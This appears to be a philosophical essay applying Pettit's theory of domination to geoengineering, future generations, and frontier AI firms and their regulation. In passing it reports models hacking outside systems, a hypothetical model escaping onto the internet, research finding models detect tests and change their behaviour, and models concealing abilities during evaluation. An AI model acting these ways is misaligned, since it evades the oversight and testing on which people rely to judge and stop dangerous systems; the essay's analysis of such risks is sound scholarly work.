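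It is easier to extend contestation across borders than voting. The tribunal could hear anyone the plant endangers, whatever their nationality, and the two countries could appoint its members jointly. But both governments would have to agree, and the one that collects the plant's taxes has less reason to. Large companies make the problem worse because they operate in many countries. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, argues that multinational technology companies are hard to hold accountable in a world of separate nation-states, and that rapid innovation makes them even harder to regulate.

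In *Who May Geoengineer*, the philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith (2021; not the Smith who wrote about the 100,000 revolvers) argues that climate change already involves domination of this kind, by countries with high emissions over those with low emissions. The high emitters have more bargaining power because they are less vulnerable to warming and no agreement can work without them. He notes that there are no global elections or climate courts in which a small country could hold them to account. Even if the Paris Agreement on climate change made things much fairer, he thinks, it would still be a decision that the powerful had made for the weak. Money also could not make up for some losses, such as the loss of a homeland.

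### A thermostat for the whole planet

Solar geoengineering would give a few actors a similar but more concentrated power. It means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, and the most seriously discussed method is releasing tiny sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. According to Smith, this could slow warming within months but would probably disrupt rainfall, possibly threatening food and water supplies for millions of people. He thinks a medium-sized country, a large company or a rich foundation may be able to afford it. Whoever did it would impose a risk that no one on Earth could escape and hardly anyone could vote on.

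In one of his examples, rising seas are about to destroy an island country, Oceania, which saves itself by releasing particles. He doesn't think this is ordinary self-defence, because much of the harm would fall on poor countries in Africa and Asia that have done little to cause warming. But he argues that Oceania might be permitted to do it as a kind of revolution, to change an unjust order that offers no lawful way out. He accepts that it would violate innocent people's legitimate entitlements. A farmer whose rains failed as a result could therefore make much the same complaint against Oceania that Oceania makes against the rich countries. The domination Oceania has suffered may help to excuse its action, but the farmer still has no control over that action.

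The countries with the best claim to use geoengineering are in practice the least able to use it. In an outline for a second paper, *Who May Geoengineer II*, Smith considers letting them delegate the work to somebody richer, as Estonia relies on NATO for its defence. He thinks this would be just only if they kept "substantive control" over whoever did the work. He suggests releasing the money in stages, holding regular independent audits and, if the delegate is a company, giving the countries part ownership of it. Releasing the money in stages would let the countries stop the delegate beforehand, by refusing to fund the next stage. But he doubts that the Marshall Islands could control a delegate like SpaceX or the European Union.

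It is uncertain how much of this power anyone has yet. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. If nobody can do so yet, then on Pettit's theory nobody dominates the rest of us in this way, though we have reason to worry about who might. Some people do seem to want the capacity. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young 2026) reports that the start-up hopes to sell to governments. In *Planetary Power* (2026), Lazard sees states and companies increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage while governance lags behind. If Stardust sold only to governments, the company would not decide whether to use the particles, but a government that bought them would still answer only to its own citizens for the particles'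 effects on everyone else.

### People who aren't born yet

One generation's decision to start geoengineering could also oblige later generations to continue it for centuries, because if it stopped suddenly, the warming that the particles had been masking would arrive very quickly. Strzelecki (2024) quotes Elizabeth Kolbert, who compares a sudden stop to "opening a globe-sized oven door". In *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, McKinnon argues that even research could begin to lock later generations in and recklessly endanger them, although well-aimed governance could slow or stop this. Gardiner and McKinnon warn that the generation that starts geoengineering may think mainly of its own concerns.

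Republicans in general face the question of whether the living can dominate people who aren't born yet, which is the subject of Katz's *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity* (2017). Pettit's distinction between actual and merely possible agents doesn't rule out such domination, because the powerful agents exist and only their victims are still to come. The living know that somebody will be alive later, much as the drunk driver knows that somebody will be around the bend. If that is enough knowledge for domination, the living can dominate those later people, whoever they turn out to be.

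Unborn people can't use these remedies, because they can't consent, leave, sue, vote or object. A state could appoint an official to object for them, but they couldn't dismiss her if she did it badly. Probably the best the living can do is avoid decisions that later people can't reverse. Suppose a factory can either pump its waste solvent deep underground, where nobody could recover it, or keep it in tanks that the villagers' grandchildren could empty. The tanks would leave the grandchildren some control, but also in more danger if tanks are more likely to leak, and nobody can ask the grandchildren which they would prefer.

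## AI firms that set a catastrophic risk and who can overrule them

Some people who run AI companies think that what they are building could kill everyone on Earth. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the company was planning a way for people around the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved himself, he would be asking why these people got to decide what happened to him. The philosopher Émile Torres quotes this remark in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* and points out that OpenAI never created such a board.

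In Pettit's terms, Altman was imagining himself as someone OpenAI would dominate. Applied to frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable models, the argument goes like this:

1. These firms can raise everyone's chance of dying, or of living under AI systems that nobody controls.
2. Their leaders know that they can.
3. The firms decide how much danger to create.
4. The people in danger can't stop those decisions, contest them or move somewhere safer.
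5. So the firms dominate them, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

*Digital Domination* also uses Pettit's theory against technology companies, but its examples are advertising and social media, so an argument about catastrophe needs its own evidence. Obviously, nobody could move somewhere safer, but the other claims are harder to establish.

### What the firms know

Pettit thinks people can't dominate anyone without knowing that they have the power, so it matters what the firms' leaders believe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, before the company existed. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic says that AI may change the world as much as any technology ever has and may be among the most dangerous, and it calls its decision to build AI anyway a "calculated bet". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns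 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares in 2026, it warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The prospectus's warning about the end of humanity seems to be more than a legal precaution. Lawyers list remote dangers in prospectuses so that investors can't complain later, but ordinary businesses don't list this one, and the warning matches what Amodei writes when he isn't selling shares.

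Many employees are worried too. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies develop AIs above a given level of ability. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

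The knowledge condition, though, has the awkward result that domination is easiest to prove against whichever firm gives the most warnings. If the head of another firm sincerely thinks that AI could never cause a catastrophe, he may be creating just as much danger as Amodei. But like the woman who didn't know that her boiler was leaking, he doesn't dominate anyone in this way on Pettit's theory. The factory owners who never tested their tanks couldn't plead ignorance so easily, because they knew that solvent was poisonous, whereas people disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The best complaint against a sincere sceptic is probably that he was careless not to find out.

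### If the danger isn't real

Views of the danger differ widely. Torres cites figures of 25 per cent from Amodei and 20 per cent from Elon Musk for the chance that AI kills everyone. Neither figure comes from an agreed method, and the two men may not have had quite the same outcome in mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, people in Washington dismissed it as a hoax. Fist, Khan and colleagues take a position somewhere in between in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, finding evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but thinking it less clear how much this would speed up improvements in AI's abilities.

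In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) thinks the present risk of human extinction is well into double-digit percentages. He compares AI firms to a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it starts to lift and asks his passengers whether he should jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, had far more to offer than five minutes, but his passengers were all eight billion people, and he hadn't asked them. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed, so if the release imposed a risk at all, it was a pure risk, meaning one that didn't result in the harm.

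Whether a catastrophe was ever possible makes a great difference to the domination argument. Häggström describes the physicists who prepared the first nuclear test in 1945. A few of them had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They thought it very unlikely, but their report ended by recommending further work, and the test went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire, so the people in charge never had the power to ignite it, and nobody was in their power in that respect. They were like someone who fires an empty revolver that he thinks is loaded. Maheshwari's account can explain why it was still wrong to gamble with everyone's lives, but Pettit's can't.

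Pettit thinks power is objectionable however unlikely its holder is to use it. His argument therefore applies to AI firms even if they are unlikely to act recklessly, but it still matters how likely recklessness would be to cause a catastrophe. Someone with a working revolver has power over others even if he will almost certainly never fire it, but he has much less if the revolver would almost certainly fail to fire. Anyone who accuses AI firms of dominating humanity therefore has to argue that the danger is substantial, and can't leave that question to engineers.

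AI firms already have power over the people whom next year's models may endanger, because each firm can start the training run that produces such a model without asking them. One might object that no firm can release next year's model today, so the firms are less like Plant B, the chemical plant with no licence, than like an empty field where somebody might build another plant. But unlike the plant that might be built there, the firms already exist and can begin the work now.

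Suppose villagers think there is a one-in-ten chance that a factory's new solvent is poisonous, while the owners, who have read the same studies, think it is one in a million. If the solvent is harmless, the owners never had the power to poison anyone with it, so the villagers can't yet be sure that they are in the owners' power. But the owners are acting on their own estimate, and the villagers can't get anyone to check it. While nobody knows who is right, the villagers can reasonably demand that somebody independent investigate and be able to act on the findings. Häggström similarly thinks that AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

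This leaves open how small a risk must be to be acceptable. Häggström quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development because AI might save us from other disasters. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though his argument doesn't depend on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Even if Aaronson is right about the benefits, a firm that used his figure would be deciding for people who would choose a very different one.

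### Decisions that only the firms could reverse

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on such things as how carefully a developer trains a model, what safeguards it adds, and whether it is "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On his account, developers also choose how large a risk to impose, unlike the friend playing Russian roulette, whose revolver holds one bullet.

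AI firms can't measure the catastrophic risk they impose very well. Häggström points out that no amount of testing covers every situation a model will meet, and that a model may conceal its abilities during a test. So the firms decide how careful to be and when to go ahead, but they don't fully decide how much danger there will be. That much control still seems enough to support the argument that they subject others to their power, since a drunk driver does so without knowing the odds of a crash.

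Anthropic's changes to its safety commitments show how much discretion AI firms have. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, promises to stop in certain circumstances whether or not its competitors did. Anthropic had made these promises itself, and nobody outside the company could hold it to them. Critics later cited the decision in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, which *The Next Web* reported in November. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) discusses an earlier change, from May 2025, that outside observers thought had weakened Anthropic's safety policy. No external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences.

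A firm that stops voluntarily has the same discretion. Suppose a firm halts the training of its most capable model because the model has found a way onto the internet, then resumes a few weeks later with a new system that can shut down a training run almost immediately. People may well be safer as a result, but the firm decided when the danger was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to restart. The new system gives outsiders no control unless one of them can trigger a shutdown.

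Outside scrutiny is worth less if the firm controls what the public may read. Suppose the firm shows its internal data to an independent evaluator but removes the most informative evidence from the published report because it could help competitors go faster. That may be a good reason, but the firm decides whether it is good enough. When a government wants to keep evidence secret in a trial, a judge can look at the evidence and refuse the request.

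A pause that a firm chooses for itself resembles the kindly master's restraint. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it, but other people still have to hope that Anthropic would change its mind in time. Parekh lists some of the steps that Anthropic announced in November. It delayed training its next model until at least January, paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. They make people safer while they last, but on Pettit's view they don't make people any freer, because Anthropic can end them whenever it likes.

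AI firms are under more pressure than a slaveholder, so the comparison is imperfect. Amodei says he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies often then take more interest in whatever safety practice attracted the new hires. Pettit accepts that social pressure can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough. But a few talented engineers have most of this influence, and everybody else depends on what those engineers happen to care about.

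Anthropic has also given outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. In Simpson's example, a drinker gives his friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and tells her to make him wait for it. The evaluators are more like a friend who may look inside the cabinet whenever she wants. Their access is useful, but someone else still needs the power to restrain the company.

### What officials can stop

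The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine one that refuses. These powers concern the European market, so a company that withdrew its model from Europe could keep using it in its San Francisco offices, perhaps to help build the next one. The Act doesn't require anyone to get permission before starting a training run.

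American state laws on AI mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that both states also require system cards, documents that assess a model's abilities and dangers. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and can be fined if they don't comply. As Rost notes, SB 53 covers reporting and gives no authority over deployment. New York's law doesn't let an official block a release or a training run either. A government could perhaps try to use its general emergency powers, but those alone would give people little security, just as they would give little to people living near a chemical plant.

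The federal government has mostly relied on the firms to regulate themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu reports that the accord calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. On the domination view, a firm that feels morally bound can still dominate the people it puts at risk, just as a kind master still dominates his slaves.

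Rost compares six ways of governing AI, or of governing something AI might resemble, on six dimensions. One is non-domination, which Rost takes from Pettit and tests by asking whether the people affected can effectively contest decisions. Another is corrigibility, which concerns whether anyone outside can correct or stop the system. The ratings on these two dimensions are:

| Arrangement | Non-domination | Corrigibility |
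|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Strained | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Failing |
| AI firms' voluntary commitments | Failing | Strained |

Rost describes the firms' position as domination "in Pettit's precise sense", because the people affected have no practical way to contest decisions about deploying models. The firms' commitments also fail on legitimacy, accountability and resilience.

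We shouldn't put too much weight on the individual ratings. Rost made them alone, with Rost's own framework, and offers them as hypotheses for others to test. Some are debatable. The British institute gets the better rating for non-domination, but it can evaluate frontier models only because the firms let it, and it can't block their release, so it gives the public hardly more control over those models than the voluntary commitments do. The commitments get the better rating for corrigibility because firms can correct themselves, which a republican shouldn't count for much. Rost admits that a reviewer might rate this as failing too. Rost also argues that the firms dominate people because there is no way to contest their decisions, but doesn't settle how much harm those decisions could do.

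Medical devices are a more useful comparison than the ratings. The US Food and Drug Administration can recall a device or withdraw its approval. It can also agree in advance on which changes a manufacturer may make to an AI device without a new review. Rost suggests the same arrangement for frontier models, with a compulsory review of anything outside the agreed limits. Advance approval would also help at Plant B, where the tribunal delays the installation of a safer valve, because the owner could get a whole class of safety improvements approved beforehand.

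But an official who can stop a model also needs to know when to do so. Rost cites research in which models detected that they were being tested with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. An inspector can count the centrifuges at a nuclear site, whereas an AI test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Rost replies, in effect, that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works. That is true, and it may be the best argument for letting regulators act on suspicion. But it also gives them a good deal of discretion, which the firms will call arbitrary, perhaps rightly.

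### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation on frontier AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in some detail:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
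- Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the models. The government could block releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with roughly the access of employees.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Parekh gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, against the 14 that Anthropic has chosen for itself.
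- The law would also moderate how fast AI's abilities advance across the industry. According to Parekh, this would involve blocking more capable models that didn't come with matching gains in safety and security.

By the republican standard, this is much better than any voluntary pause. An official could overrule a firm before it acted, both during training and at release, and the firm couldn't escape by changing its own policy. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that they aren't arbitrary or secretive. Pettit has the same worry, since a regulator who could act as she pleased would be another master.

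The process Amodei describes applies to decisions to block a model, which are the ones a company would want to challenge. The public would need a way to challenge approvals. Suppose an agency is short of staff, or its head used to work for a frontier firm, and it approves a training run that outside scientists think is reckless. If only the company can appeal, the people in danger depend on the agency's goodwill instead of the firm's. Giving outside scientists or state governments a right to demand a review would help, as long as they could see the evidence. People in other countries would still have no say in a US law.

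The value of a power to block also depends on when an official may use it. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Suppose Plant B's owner wants to switch to the process that has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing all 10,000 of his neighbours. An explosion would kill 200 times as many people as the bill's threshold, but it probably wouldn't happen for decades, so it is hardly imminent. Under a rule like this, the inspector might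 have to let him go ahead.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by two members of Congress, and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law, and that some of its ideas on pacing were still too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and argues that circulating the text at all showed what the company would settle for. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This response is some evidence against the claim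 that nobody can contest what the firms do. But critics got the chance only because someone had leaked the draft, and they changed a proposal to Congress rather than a decision about a model.

OpenAI's June proposal has a different weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that it would require a federal evaluation before each release, but the evaluators couldn't block a model even if their findings were unfavourable, and the developer could release it without their findings if they missed a deadline.

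None of these proposals is law. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's was poorly received outside Anthropic. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, seem keener on regulation than the Republicans, but one academic told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed.

### Consent and the charge of tyranny

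Häggström's taxi driver asks his passengers for their consent, which Altman did not do. But Häggström, like Hansson, doesn't think individual consent can work for a technology that affects everyone, so he wants collective consent instead. This would take elections in which the campaigns centred on the risk from AI and voters were well informed about it. He wrote that nothing like this existed in August 2025.

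The 2026 midterm elections in the United States came a little closer to asking the public about AI. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that voters had signaled they were unhappy about AI. But a voter can be unhappy about AI because of her job or her electricity bill and have no view on whether Anthropic should start its next training run. An election is also a clumsy way to ask her, because the candidates differ on other issues too.

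Torres makes the harsher charge that AI companies are subjecting people to tyranny by building an extraordinarily powerful technology without their permission. Torres asks us to imagine a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing a new compound that might spontaneously detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop it. This is a good comparison because it draws attention to the lack of officials who could do the same to an AI company. The fertiliser company's neighbours wouldn't need to persuade it of anything, since officials could shut it down that afternoon.

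"Domination" is a better word than "tyranny", which usually means rule, because Anthropic doesn't give the public orders and a person can be in someone's power without ever receiving a command. Torres also lumps the danger of extinction in with many other grievances, such as low-quality AI videos and the firms' use of other people's work. Some of these are serious, but people can object to them without thinking that AI might kill anyone. Torres is too confident that the public would vote to end the whole enterprise. The evidence includes a Pew survey in which half of American adults said that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, but people can be concerned about a technology without wanting to end it.

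If a well-informed public voted to continue, Torres's charge should lapse as far as consent is concerned. But domination could remain if the vote left the firms free to set the level of danger afterwards, just as a town that votes to let a chemical plant open hasn't agreed to everything its owner does later.

### The firms' replies

Amodei expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. This reply is stronger than the taxi example suggests, because someone with a fatal disease may have far more to gain from faster progress than five minutes, and might willingly accept Aaronson's 2 per cent risk. If a healthy person could stop the research on his own, the patient would be in his power. The benefits are therefore a strong reason against individual vetoes, and may even justify taking some risk. But they don't explain why the firms should make the decision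 among themselves, when the patient and the healthy person both have an interest in it and no control over it.

The firms can also reply that their conduct is lawful. That answers Torres's suggestion that a sane society would put their chief executives on trial. It doesn't answer the complaint about domination, because Plant B's owner also acts lawfully, and the complaint is partly that the law lets him. A better reply is that elected politicians have considered the matter and chosen to let the firms regulate themselves. If so, the firms have their power with the public's permission, and the public can withdraw it. But a town council that lets a contractor check his own work doesn't control that work just because it can hire someone else next year. The longer a new law takes, the more decisions the firms will have made without it, and some of those may be impossible to reverse. Most of the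 people in danger also had no vote in electing those politicians.

The firms' strongest reply to the charge of domination may be that they are asking for regulation themselves. Amodei wants the government to be able to stop his company from training a model, so it is hard to accuse him of clinging to arbitrary power. He deserves credit for this, as Torvald Helmer would if he campaigned to change the laws that put him in charge of his wife, Nora. But Nora would remain in his power until the laws changed, and she might want someone else to draft the new ones. The October bill suggests that the public should be equally careful about rules that a frontier firm writes for itself. Amodei can fairly answer that he can't pass a law, and that people who want one should complain to Congress, as Pettit's theory allows them to.

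## Competing firms and states, and who holds the dominating power

Amodei can't slow down his competitors either. If Anthropic stopped building frontier models, OpenAI, Google and companies in China could carry on. Each company could say the same about the others, so perhaps none of them has the world at its mercy. This argument is harder to answer than the firms' appeals to the law or to AI's benefits because, if it's right, no company has the power people are complaining about.

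Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow its own work but not the work of others, and that the same is true of countries. They think everyone therefore moves faster than anyone thinks wise, and nobody is in a position to say no. They want whoever builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

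A firm could answer all of these questions well without affecting the danger from its rivals. The question about outsiders is closest to Pettit's concern. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that, at most laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything.

### Three firms

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, each add an independent 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would kill everyone. The chance that all three avoid it is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97.03 per cent, so the total risk is about 2.97 per cent. If A stops, the total falls to 1.99 per cent.

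A therefore controls slightly less than one percentage point of the total risk, which amounts to about 78 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. If A were the only firm, it would undoubtedly have power over other people's lives, and it is hard to see how B and C could reduce that power by adding more danger. Similarly, if a slave has three masters who are each strong enough to beat him without help, the fact that none of them can restrain the other two doesn't make him any freer.

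The objection seems plausible partly because "controlling the total risk" can mean either being able to make everyone safe or being able to endanger everyone. Each firm has only the second power. A can't bring the total below 1.99 per cent, but if it abandoned its safety tests and its own risk rose to 50 per cent, the total would be about 51 per cent, and B and C couldn't bring it below 50 per cent however careful they were. Domination requires only a power to interfere, so the objection fails in this example.

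Each person can complain to A about the 1 per cent it adds and about its power to add more, but not normally about the danger from B. In practice, though, the risks are unlikely to be independent. If A announces a new model and B skips some tests to catch up, A has affected B's share of the risk as well as its own.

### When a rival fills the gap

Now suppose that when A stops, its engineers join a new firm, D, which buys A's chips and adds a 1 per cent risk. The total is 2.97 per cent again, so A has given up its business without making anyone safer. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation needed.

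If a complaint against A has to show that people would be safer without A, D's arrival defeats it. The complaint about power survives, because A can still raise the risk it imposes whenever it likes, and D doesn't prevent that. Similarly, a master keeps his power over a slave even when another buyer is waiting at the market. Jaarte makes a related point about acts in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, arguing that someone who shoots a man has still murdered him even if another killer would have shot him a second later.

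Because of D, people gain nothing by asking A to stop. They would do better to ask A to accept outside control over its work and to support a law that would also bind D.

A might reply that competition leaves it no choice. Jaarte considers this excuse on behalf of investors who move their money abroad when a government raises taxes, and answers that power is uncontrolled when the people subject to it don't control it. Pressure from competitors doesn't give those people control. Jaarte adds that it is hard to tell investors who must move their money to survive from those who merely find it profitable. It is just as hard to tell whether a firm must release a model early to survive. D may also need a year to catch up, so waiting would reduce the danger for that year and give a government time to pass a law.

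### Whether the rivals are a team

In the three-firm example, each firm is dangerous by itself. Jaarte describes a harder case, in which Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river. Each plant's waste would be harmless to the fish by itself, but the two together would form a poison. Alice and Andy each independently tell Bart, a fisherman, that they will dump their waste unless he pays $1,000 a month for its disposal. Bart has to pay one of them, but it doesn't matter which. Similarly, two firms might build AI systems that were harmless separately but dangerous when they interacted. If neither firm has power over people by itself, perhaps the two have it jointly.

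Lovett and Pettit use the term "capable team" for a group like the white customers in the segregated café. Its members may not yet want to interfere, but each knows that the others would back him if he did.

The leaders of rival AI firms know that the others are worried too. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist all signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter about slowing AI development. But the firms don't share an aim of endangering people, and each would probably be glad if the others stopped. If A began a reckless training run, it couldn't expect B and C to support it. They would be more likely to report it, or to hurry so as not to fall behind.

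The firms don't seem to be a team for imposing risk, even though Lovett and Pettit find a common purpose among some opponents. They think voters for rival parties share the goal of playing by democratic rules, much as tennis players share the goal of having a match. But a tennis player needs an opponent, whereas A could endanger everyone even if B and C didn't exist. If the firms lobbied together to stop officials from gaining power over them, they might be a team for keeping the public powerless, but that would need separate evidence.

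The competing AI laboratories are much closer to a team that wants to slow down than to rivals in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that AI may soon have to slow down, though no laboratory can risk doing so alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each firm would do better by carrying on even if the others stopped. Yet Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so. If Anthropic means this and its rivals feel the same way, the laboratories are willing to stop together but lack an agreed way to do it and a way to check that the others have stopped.

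### One employer and every firm

Other republicans think that people can be unfree even when those with power over them don't act together. Tom O'Shea's *Are Workers Dominated?*, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2019), asks how a worker who may leave any employer can be under employers' power. He answers that she can refuse any one of them but not all of them. If she needs a wage to eat and to take part in society as an equal, her life depends on many separate hiring and firing decisions that she doesn't control. Even if the employers don't collude, she has to keep at least one of them happy and accept whatever conditions they all impose. O'Shea quotes a writer who compares such workers to a prisoner whose jailer tosses him the keys to identical cells. He calls the workers' situation structural domination because it comes from the positions that workers and employers occupy.

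This helps with the case of Bart, who has to satisfy Alice or Andy even though they have never spoken, and it helps explain why reforming one AI firm isn't enough. Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, similarly argues that structural domination under capitalism requires collective power but no joint agency. To the dominators and the dominated he adds a third party, the roles and norms that uphold the relation between them. Investors might play such a role in AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made deals for up to $517 billion of computing power in eleven months, many of them extending years ahead. A firm with such commitments will find it hard to stop even if its leaders want to.

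But competition, which Pettit thinks can reduce an employer's power, makes the danger from AI worse. More employers give a worker more choice because she needs only one to hire her, but people's safety from AI depends on every firm being careful, so each additional firm adds to the risk. If ten firms each added an independent 1 per cent risk, the total would be about 9.6 per cent.

The difference also makes the complaint against a single AI firm stronger than the complaint against a single employer, because a worker with several good offers can ignore a bad employer, but nobody can ignore A. The structural account usefully adds to the complaint against A, especially by explaining why even a conscientious firm may hurry, but it doesn't replace that complaint in the three-firm example.

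On Jaarte's view, which is narrower than O'Shea's, an unorganised group dominates someone only if its members' shared pattern of behaviour actually interferes with that person's basic liberties. Otherwise any crowd that might behave badly would dominate everyone, which is the difficulty Simpson raised. Jaarte accepts that this gives up Pettit's idea that unused power is enough for domination. Applied to AI, firms whose models were dangerous only in combination would dominate nobody until they began to create the danger.

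### Complaining to someone who isn't to blame

If the race between firms is the problem, it may be nobody's fault. Pettit thinks people can still complain to whoever could put it right. If a new technology makes workers' hard-earned skills useless, for example, they can complain to the state even if there is no offender. He warns against turning every complaint into an indictment, because that could distract people from rebuilding their institutions.

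This suits the three-firm case well. Someone who faces a 2.97 per cent risk can ask her government to reduce it without first proving that A, B or C has behaved badly. AI firms sometimes point to government too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an OpenAI report which said that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. But firms can still be at fault when people can also complain to their government. If A skipped a test that it could easily have afforded, A is to blame for that, even if no one is to blame for the race.

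Suppose A and B are in the United States and C is in China. The American government could stop A and B, which would bring the total risk down to 1 per cent, twice the reduction that any one firm could make. By letting both firms continue, the government might be dominating people, or it might only be failing to protect them.

Pettit allows that a refusal to act can be interference, as when a pharmacist won't sell an urgently needed medicine. But O'Shea points out that this depends on what people normally expect, and that the powerful can influence those expectations. If everyone got used to AI firms regulating themselves, the government's inaction would seem normal and would no longer count as interference. O'Shea prefers to ask whether someone has unchecked power over another person's access to what she needs to live as an equal citizen, including physical security. The manager of a small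 homeless shelter may have such power over a man with nowhere else to sleep, even though refusing him a bed takes nothing from him.

Americans have some control over their government, since they can vote, sue and protest, so their better complaint is that it has failed in its duty. For republicans, that duty is above all to protect citizens from one another's unchecked power. A woman in Kenya has no such control over the US government. Her own government can't stop A or B, so she depends on the US government much as the homeless man depends on the manager. By not acting, the US government could be both failing in its duty to Americans and dominating Kenyans.

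The American government can reply that it has no power over C. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. This is the firms' objection applied to countries, and it deserves the same answer. The government can't remove the last 1 per cent, but it still decides about the rest. If C would expand to fill the gap, the government has a reason to negotiate with China, but the woman in Kenya has no more control than before.

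### An agreement among the firms

Suppose A, B and C agree to go more slowly, and each one's risk falls to 0.3 per cent. The total is then about 0.9 per cent, less than a third of what it was. The agreement also gives each firm an outside check it lacked before, because the other two can hold it to the terms. Such an agreement would be hard to arrange. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

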